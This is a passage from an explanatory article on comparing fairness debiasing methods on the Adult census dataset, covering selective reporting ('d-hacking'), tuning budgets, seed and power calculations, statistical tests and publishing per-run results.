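Results also varied by state. Learned fair representations reduced the demographic parity gap by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. Models trained in one state had unpredictable gaps in other states, while gaps in the national data stayed almost constant from 2014 to 2018. Replacing Adult with ACSIncome data from a single state would still give results for only one population.

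### The case for keeping Adult

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fairness studies still commonly rely on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Papers from 2026 that test methods on Adult include *The Pokémon Theorem*, *FairRF* and Zhao and Ng's paper on averaging models. These examples don't show what share of researchers still use the dataset.

The main argument for keeping Adult is that hundreds of papers report results on it, and a new method tested only on ACSIncome can't be compared with them. The supplied test file also lets every study evaluate on the same people, and the dataset is small enough that repeating a training run fifty times takes little compute. Ding and colleagues themselves praise the Census Bureau's careful data collection and documentation, which many machine learning datasets lack.

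A researcher can also use both Adult and the newer census tasks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* includes Adult because it is a de facto benchmark, and three of the newer tasks because Adult has known problems. This is a sensible compromise, but including Adult does little to make results comparable with earlier papers if those papers prepared it in different ways.

### What papers report

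Han and colleagues found that accuracy on Adult varied by 17 percentage points across five papers published between 2013 and 2018, which suggests that past results are hard to compare. One of the papers reports an accuracy of about 68%, which is 8 points worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

Han and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between papers to inconsistent data preparation and different splits. These can't fully explain the differences, because the papers also propose different debiasing methods, some of which may reduce accuracy more than others. Splits alone should matter little, since the accuracy of Han and colleagues' baseline barely changed with new splits and seeds.

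Many papers also report results from a single training run. Qian and colleagues searched 24,186 papers from leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2016 and 2020, and found 32 about the fairness of deep learning. Only 11 of these repeated training with identical settings. Only four had code that worked well enough for Qian and colleagues to reproduce the results. The survey covers deep learning on any dataset, so it is weak evidence about papers that train simpler models on Adult.

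Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, surveyed 142 papers that used tabular datasets, including Adult. They examined documentation and code but did not count repeated runs, so their survey doesn't update the 34.4% figure. For half of 262 prediction experiments, the papers did not clearly state which columns the model used. Code was available for only 39% of the 280 dataset uses they examined.

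Good documentation at least lets readers find mistakes. Ten of the 22 papers that used the German Credit dataset took each applicant's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

To see whether undocumented choices matter, Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used Bank, the Portuguese marketing dataset, and had prepared it in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version, with ten splits, and ranked the models. The rankings by F1 score were similar across versions (average correlation 0.75), but the rankings by equalized odds gap were almost unrelated (0.04). Rankings of debiasing methods were also unstable.

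Part of that instability is expected because the versions don't all use the same protected groups. Some papers compared age groups and others compared people by job or marital status, and a model can treat young and old people equally but not married and single people. Noise also lowers the correlation, because the gap between age groups on Bank varies widely from seed to seed. The experiment still shows that calling a model the fairest on Bank means little unless the paper states how it prepared the data.

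The surveyed papers date from 2021 or earlier, so these practices may have changed since. A check of papers from 2023 found them much the same, except that folktables had been adopted rapidly.

### How true numbers can mislead

When a paper reports one split, one pair of groups or one fairness measure, readers can't tell how many others the researcher tried. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, even though that fairness may not carry over to other people. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

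Researchers trained four types of model, all with debiasing, on ten random splits of Boston mortgage records. They then picked the split on which logistic regression had its smallest demographic parity gap between women and men.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the selected split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
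| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression has by far the largest average gap, but on the selected split it looks like the fairest of the four models. A paper that printed only the last column would therefore be misleading, even though every number in it was correct. They found the same pattern on German Credit, where logistic regression's gap was 9.2 points on average and 0.8 on its best split. That example is weaker because the other models' average gaps were between 8.1 and 8.9 points, so logistic regression may not be less fair than the others.

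Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two other ways to report results selectively, one of which is to choose which groups to compare. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model that was right 75% of the time regardless of attribute. If each attribute splits the people roughly in half, the gap in error rates between the two halves has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 such gaps would typically be close to 30 points, even though the model is unbiased.

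The usual correction for testing many groups is to widen every confidence interval, but this can hide a real gap. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on the medical survey MEPS and found that the true positive rates of two racial groups differed by 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data, the interval included zero. A company that wanted to look fair could test 133 irrelevant attributes alongside race and report that no gap was significant. The correction is meaningful only if it covers comparisons that someone had a reason to make.

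The other way to report selectively is to choose the fairness measure. For race on MEPS, four of twelve measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this, because the measures can differ even without sampling noise. In Fairlearn's adversarial example on Adult, the model had a small demographic parity gap but a large false negative rate gap, so calling it simply fair would be misleading.

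### Hacking, tuning and the search for a fairer model

Readers can rarely tell from a results table whether its author meant to deceive. Black and colleagues include accidental selection in their definition of d-hacking, while Meding and Hagendorff call fairness hacking malicious. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) describe bad practices that fall short of fraud, which they attribute to the strong incentive to report a record result. Stopping a search as soon as the results look good biases them by the same amount whether or not the researcher realises it.

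Ordinary tuning need not cause this bias. A researcher can try 50 learning rates on validation records, pick one and report its results on separate test records without misleading anyone. The search becomes misleading if the researcher uses the test records to choose the learning rate, or tries 50 settings for the new method but only one for the baseline. Leaving out another split or measure because it gives a worse result is deliberate hacking.

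American discrimination law gives companies a legitimate reason to look for models with small gaps. A company can defend a practice that harms one group more than another by showing that it serves a business need, but it can still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative will almost always exist, because many models can be equally accurate while differing in how they treat groups. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found very different gaps among models of similar accuracy in their searches on Adult, which supports this argument.

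The legal comparison is usually between selection rates, as in demographic parity, so a model that is less discriminatory in this sense may have larger gaps in error rates. It is also unclear when a company has searched enough, since another model might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a procedure for showing that a search was sufficient. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory algorithm and that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

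Even in a legitimate search, some of the apparent improvement is luck. Suppose ten equally accurate models have true gaps with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measuring each gap on validation records adds independent noise of the same size. The model with the smallest measured gap will appear about 2.2 points fairer than average, but on new people it will be only about 1.1 points fairer.

That 1.1 points is a real gain for the company, because it will use the selected model. But readers of a paper about a debiasing method will train their own models with their own seeds, so they should expect the average gap of the ten runs, not the smallest.

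## A procedure for comparing debiasing methods on Adult

A fair comparison of debiasing methods on Adult takes seven steps. Most require planning rather than computing time, and a researcher has to settle the first three before looking at any test results.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the data version, columns, groups and gap formula | Differences in preparation or arithmetic pass for differences between methods |
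| 2. Give every method, the baseline included, the same tuning budget | A new method wins because it was the only one tuned |
| 3. Choose configurations on validation records by a rule written beforehand | Lucky test results decide which configuration the paper reports |
| 4. Repeat the chosen configuration with new seeds and splits | The luck of one run passes for an effect of the method |
| 5. Compare methods at matched accuracy or matched fairness | A method gets credit for a gap that shrank because the model got worse |
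| 6. Report FPR and FNR for each group | A combined gap hides which group gained and which lost |
| 7. Publish every run | Readers see only the flattering results |

### Fixing the data and the gap

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), which tests fair models on deliberately altered inputs, describes its data briefly but completely. It uses dataset 1590 from OpenML, a public repository, and keeps the 45,222 complete records. Sex defines the groups but is not an input. Six numeric and seven categorical columns become 102 inputs, and the scaling uses only the training records. The count of six numeric columns implies that the survey weight was kept, because Adult has only six, including that weight.

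*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) starts from the same number of complete records but removes age, race, sex and country, which leaves 55 inputs. Both choices are reasonable, but if one paper reported a smaller gap than the other, readers couldn't tell whether the method or the removed columns caused the difference.

The Python package that Simson and colleagues released with FairGround automates loading, preparing and splitting the data. By default, it fills in missing values instead of dropping the affected records, and keeps only the columns that researchers often use. Researchers who use the package should therefore report its version and any settings they changed.

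The safest choice is to record both the signed FNR gap and the signed FPR gap, women minus men, and to name one as the main result. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they favour the new method.

### The same search for every method

The simplest way to equalise the tuning budget is to try the same number of configurations for each method, say 20. For a debiasing method, some of the 20 have to be used to tune the control parameter, while for the baseline all of them can be used to tune the learning rate, layers and regularisation. This is fair because anyone who adopts the debiasing method also has to tune the extra parameter.

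Tan and colleagues ran a separate hyperparameter search for each method on each of their image datasets, covering the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and the method's own settings. In a controlled experiment on predicting a continuous outcome, *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) tested every method at 17 penalty strengths, fixed in advance and including zero.

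*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compares methods less evenly. Its own method penalises gaps between small subgroups only when they are too large to be chance. On Adult, this method was tried at 14 penalty strengths and the closest competitor at nine. It also had a rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep, which the competitors lacked. Its log loss (a measure of how wrong the scores are) was 0.383, against 0.411 for the competitor, with standard errors below 0.001. Five extra penalty strengths are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The checkpoint rule might explain part of it, but testing that would require giving the competitors the same rule.

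### Choosing a configuration before testing

A written rule could read: "Among configurations whose validation FPR and FNR gaps are both within 3 points, select the most accurate. If none qualifies, record a failure." A model that predicts a low income for everyone meets the limit because its error rates are the same for every group, but this rule selects it only if no more accurate configuration qualifies.

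The weak point of this rule on Adult is the FNR gap. A validation set with a fifth of the complete records has about 334 high-earning women, so the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.9 points, and chance would mostly decide which configurations met a 3-point limit. Five-fold cross-validation trains each configuration five times and validates on a different fifth of the non-test records each time. This lowers the standard error to about 1.5 points but takes five times the compute. A configuration with a true gap of 4 points would still meet the limit about one time in four. This is one reason to report the gap measured on test records rather than the limit.

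Petrulionyte and colleagues used the validation results to set a tight, a middle and a loose fairness limit, then froze one configuration per method for each limit before looking at the test data. Their limits depend on the range of fairness gaps across all the methods, so adding a very unfair method would loosen them. Setting each limit at a fixed number of percentage points avoids this problem. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* fixes its limits before inspecting the test set and describes its main limit, 0.015, as a representative setting, "not a test-selected optimum".

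*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* chose checkpoints on validation records but picked the penalty strengths for its summary table by their test results. Each of those results is an average over 300 runs on Adult, so chance had little effect on which strengths were picked, but it would have a considerable effect with only ten runs.

If a researcher tunes on one split, then shuffles all the records and draws 35 new splits, most records that guided the tuning will turn up in some test set. The researcher can avoid this by repeating the search inside every split or, with less compute, by setting some records aside for tuning and never testing on them. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) does something similar. It creates extra datasets for tuning and then uses the same settings on all training sets of the same size, because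 searching on one set means measuring its gap repeatedly.

### How many seeds to run

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gap between runs and $\delta$ the smallest difference between two methods worth detecting. If all runs are independent, each method needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85. With $\sigma=3$ points, close to what Han and colleagues found for the equal opportunity gap on Adult, and $\delta=2$ points, this gives $2 \times 9 \times 7.85 / 4$, or about 35 runs per method.

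Pairing reduces the number. If run 1 of both methods uses the same split and data order, run 2 the next, and so on, the two gaps in a pair tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation $\rho$ between them, the difference within a pair has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

At $\rho=0.7$ that is about 11 pairs.

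| Difference to detect | Independent runs, per method | Pairs, correlation 0.5 | Pairs, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 141 | 71 | 42 |
| 2 points | 35 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 points | 16 | 8 | 5 |

Krishnamachari gives a shorter form of the paired formula, $n \approx 8/(\Delta/s)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula correctly gives about 200 seeds, but a figure caption in the same tutorial wrongly gives nearly 80.

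Both calculations assume that the gaps are roughly normally distributed with the same spread for both methods, that runs (or pairs) are independent, and that $\sigma$ is known. Estimating $\sigma$ adds about one run per method in the first case and two pairs in the second. The gaps must be signed, because absolute gaps near zero are biased and not normally distributed.

A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic. Earlier experiments suggest that on Adult the split contributes about 2.3 points to the standard deviation of the FNR gap and the seed about 1.7. Two methods that share only the split could then reach a correlation of at most about 0.63, which would require 13 pairs. Sharing the order of the training data may raise the correlation, since Ganesh, Chang and colleagues found that the gaps depend mostly on that order. But all their networks used the same loss, and a fairness penalty in only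 one of the two methods could weaken the correlation.

Runs of two methods with the same seed number are not necessarily paired, because an adversary draws extra random numbers for its starting weights, and after that the two programs may shuffle the records differently. Krishnamachari's remedy is to generate the shared randomness once and give each method a separate stream for its internal draws. On Adult, this means saving the splits and batch orders to a file before any training.

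The value of $\sigma$ usually comes from a pilot, and a small pilot can badly underestimate it. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is at least 40% too low in about one pilot out of six. A researcher on Adult whose estimate was 40% too low would put $\sigma$ at 1.8 points instead of 3, run 13 seeds per method instead of 35, and have only a 40% chance of detecting the 2-point difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on reinforcement learning, recommends at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs afterwards than the formula prescribes.

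With five seeds per method, a test can also find a statistically significant difference between identical methods. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same program, using different seeds, and got p = 0.031.

The opposite error, missing a real difference, is at least as likely. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which is not about fairness, found no significant difference with five seeds and then a clear one with fifteen (p < 0.002 against every baseline). In its simulations, when the baselines' worst cases were 1.5 times as large, five seeds detected the difference 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and fifteen 84%. The p-value is small enough that the result holds even though the data were tested twice. In general, though, someone who keeps adding seeds until p drops below 0.05 will find false differences more than 5% of the time, so the plan should set the number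 of runs.

For a fixed number of runs, adding splits reduces the standard error more than adding seeds per split. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) distinguishes the number of problems from the number of repeated runs on each, and notes that the number of problems affects power more directly. Splits of Adult play a role similar to that of problems. With the standard deviations above, 2.3 points between splits and 1.7 between seeds, thirty runs estimate a method's average FNR gap with a standard error of 0.5 points if each run has its own split, 0.8 if ten splits have three seeds each, and 1.4 if three splits have ten seeds each. The true errors are somewhat larger because the splits overlap.

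*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses 100 splits with three seeds each. Because the three runs on a split are not independent, it also averages them and checks that the order of the methods stays the same.

### When tuned, or in a typical run

Two people asking how well a debiasing method works may need different experiments. A company with a week of computing time wants to know what the method achieves after a search, while a researcher who copies the published settings and trains one network wants to know how that network will probably perform.

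For the tuned result, the search is part of the method, so each repetition has to draw a split, run all 20 configurations, choose one by the rule and test it once. The spread over repetitions then includes chance variation from the search. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) repeats the search this way on Adult and other datasets. It compares an automated search for accurate models with one that also considers fairness, and each search runs for half an hour. With 30 seeds and five folds, each type of search runs 150 times per dataset, which takes 75 hours. The 150 results are not independent, because the five folds of one seed share most of their training records. Averaging each seed's folds first gives 30 values for a statistical test.

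To estimate the result of a typical run, the comparison keeps the configuration fixed and varies only seeds and splits. Both the average and the spread matter, because the reader will get only one draw from that distribution. The share of runs whose gap exceeds some limit is also useful. If readers are likely to pick their own settings, a random sample of configurations, as in a multiverse analysis, better represents the results they can expect than any single configuration.

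A paper can report both a method's tuned result and its typical run, as long as it labels them. Comparing one method's tuned result with another's typical run is a mistake.

### A model results table

All the numbers in this table are invented. It describes 35 paired runs with fixed settings, each tested on a new random fifth of the records. The rule allowed FPR and FNR gaps of up to 3 points on validation records. The first row shows the baseline without that limit. The FNR gap is the women's rate minus the men's, shown with its standard deviation across runs.

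| Model | Accuracy | FPR, women | FPR, men | FNR, women | FNR, men | FNR gap | Runs with an FNR gap over 5 points, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one threshold | 85.8% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 8.0 ± 2.9 | 30 of 35 |
| Baseline, adjusted by group | 84.8% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 0.4 ± 2.9 | 3 of 35 |
| Method A | 84.7% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 44.0% | 42.6% | 1.4 ± 3.0 | 5 of 35 |
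| Method B | 84.0% | 6.6% | 7.9% | 43.1% | 43.9% | −0.8 ± 4.6 | 10 of 35 |

The second row applies a separate threshold for each group to the networks from the first row, with some randomisation, as Cruz and Hardt do after unprocessing. The last three rows all meet the limit, so they can be compared on accuracy. Method A is no more accurate than the adjusted baseline, and method B is less accurate. Both methods would look successful if the second row were left out.

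The separate rates show that in all three of the fairer rows, the model misses more high-earning men than the baseline did and wrongly predicts high incomes for more women. An equalized odds gap reported alone, such as 1.3, would not reveal these changes.

The last column shows that method B is unreliable. Its average gap is close to zero, but 10 of its 35 runs have a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. Even if the model treated women and men equally, about two runs in 35 would exceed 5 points because of which people happened to be in the test set. Three or five such runs are therefore unremarkable, but ten are more than this chance variation would normally produce.

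A table with one row per method also leaves out the rest of each method's trade-off curve. Smola and Smola plot one point for every setting of a method's fairness weight, next to a line that no method can cross. They shade the region where a rule exactly on the line could land by chance. Plotting every setting prevents researchers from showing only the one where their new method happens to beat the others.

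### Which test answers which question

| Question | Paired runs | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the typical gap differ? | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Welch's t-test or Mann–Whitney test |
| Does the spread between runs differ? | Pitman–Morgan test | Levene's test |
| Is the difference large enough to matter? | Average difference in points, with a 95% interval | The same |
| Are the methods practically equal? | The whole interval lies inside a margin set beforehand | The same |

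The Mann–Whitney test ranks all runs together and checks whether one method's gaps tend to be larger than the other's. Krishnamachari warns that it compares medians only if the two distributions have a similar shape. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences within pairs and assumes they are roughly symmetric. With too few runs, neither test can reach significance at the 0.05 level. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 for Mann–Whitney with three runs per method and about 0.06 for Wilcoxon with five pairs.

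Krishnamachari prefers rank tests and bootstrap intervals as the default because they assume less about the data. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test because, in their experiments, a bootstrap over a handful of seeds found false differences about 10% of the time instead of 5%. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The t-test is usually the better choice for error-rate gaps on Adult, because each signed gap is a difference between averages over hundreds of people and so should be close to normally distributed. But if a method sometimes collapses into predicting a low income for everyone, the gaps fall into two clusters, and the number of collapsed runs is more informative than any test.

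None of the tests in the first row would detect that method B's results vary widely between runs. Levene's test compares how far each method's runs lie from their own centre, so it can distinguish a steady method from an unsteady one with the same average. However, it needs many runs. With ten runs per method, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant, and with 35 it has to be about 1.4 times the other. Method B's standard deviation is 4.6 and the adjusted baseline's is 2.9, a ratio of 1.6. Levene's test is slightly too conservative on paired runs, whereas the Pitman–Morgan test uses the pairing.

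A p-value does not measure the size of an effect, and with enough runs even a difference of 0.1 points becomes significant. Many papers therefore add Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. For a difference of 2 points and a $\sigma$ of 3, d is 0.67. But on Adult, a larger test set would shrink the standard deviation and raise d without any change in how the models treat people. Points are easier to judge because they can be converted to a number of people. On the supplied test file, 2 points of women's FNR correspond to about 12 high-earning women.

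A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. Suppose the plan named half a point as the largest accuracy difference to ignore. If the 95% interval for method A's accuracy minus the adjusted baseline's runs from −0.2 to 0.0 points, the researcher can call the two equivalent. An interval from −2 to 2 points also includes zero, but it is too wide to support that claim.

Making several comparisons requires a correction, because five independent tests of methods that have no effect, each at the 5% level, produce at least one false success 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 1%, which raises the number of runs needed from 35 to about 53, or the number of pairs from 11 to 16. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, which suits a large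 benchmark better than a paper with one main claim. The number of tests includes those for every fairness measure that could have become the main result.

All of these tests treat a run as the unit of analysis. If every run uses the supplied test file, their conclusions apply only to the 16,281 people in that file. Generalising to other people requires the two-level bootstrap, which resamples both seeds and people.

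### Publishing the runs and describing the method

A file with one row per run is enough for most purposes. Each row needs the method, the full configuration, the seed, the split and eight counts: true and false positives and negatives for women and for men. A reader can compute any version of any gap from these counts. Storing the individual predictions as well makes paired comparisons possible. About a thousand runs produce some ten million yes-or-no predictions, which fit in roughly 10 megabytes.

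The file should include failed runs. Krishnamachari recommends writing down the criteria for excluding runs before starting, never excluding a run because of its result, and reporting how many were excluded. If an adversarial network collapses in four of 35 runs, users need to know about those failures as much as the average gap across the other 31.

The main figure can also show the results for each seed. Petrulionyte and colleagues count how often, across 21 datasets, each method has the lowest error among those within a fairness limit. They show the average as a bar and each of the 11 seeds as a separate point, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the seed.

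A table of runs doesn't explain what a method does, and names are a poor guide. FFB's "adversarial debiasing", for example, leaves out the projection term of the 2018 method. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a standard information sheet for each implementation of a debiasing method. It has six parts:

| Part of the sheet | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Name, authors, software version, licence, source paper |
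| Method description | Type of method, learning task, kind of data |
| Pipeline architecture | Whether it acts before, during or after training, and on which models |
| Fairness type | The exact definition it enforces, the groups it can handle, and whether it guarantees a limit or only has a control parameter |
| Implementation constraints | Programming language, compatible packages, data format, settings |
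| Tested use cases | Datasets and results so far |

Most parts combine fixed labels, which make methods searchable, with free text for the details. Defrance and colleagues examined the online documentation of 20 methods in five software packages and found no consistent place for this information. The documentation for 13 of the methods did not clearly state which kinds of groups the method can handle, for instance two groups or several. They started the collection by publishing 24 sheets on a searchable website.

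The fairness part of the sheet is the most useful for a comparison on Adult. Readers can see from it that one method targets demographic parity and another equalized odds before they rank the methods on the FNR gap. The sheet describes the method but not the experiment, so the file of runs is still needed.

### What the procedure costs

Except in the last row, the table shows the number of training runs for five debiasing methods and a baseline. Each search covers 20 configurations with five-fold cross-validation. It selects three configurations for each debiasing method, one for each of three gap limits, but only one for the baseline, whose thresholds can be adjusted to meet all three limits without retraining. The hours assume that runs happen one at a time and take two minutes each, about what FFB's code needs on Adult.

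| Design | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One search per method, then 35 runs per chosen configuration | 1,160 | 39 |
| The same with 11 pairs | 776 | 26 |
| Search repeated in each of 11 splits | 6,776 | 226 |
| One method and the baseline, one gap limit, 10 configurations, 11 pairs | 122 | 4 |

Experiments on Adult can take little compute. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trained 4,200 small networks on it in an estimated three to six hours on a laptop, running eight processes at a time, although each network used only 4,522 records. Tan and colleagues' image benchmark took more than 10,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

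When computing time is short, researchers should first reduce the number of methods, then the number of gap limits, and then the number of configurations, which should be cut equally for every method. Late checkpoints can replace some of the repeated runs if the learning rate is constant. Pairing, separate test records and counts for each group take almost no computing time, so they should stay. Krishnamachari puts the practical minimum at ten seeds. With ten pairs and a correlation of 0.7, the smallest difference in the FNR gap that a study on Adult can detect is a little over 2 points. Researchers should report this limit so that readers don't treat smaller differences as results.
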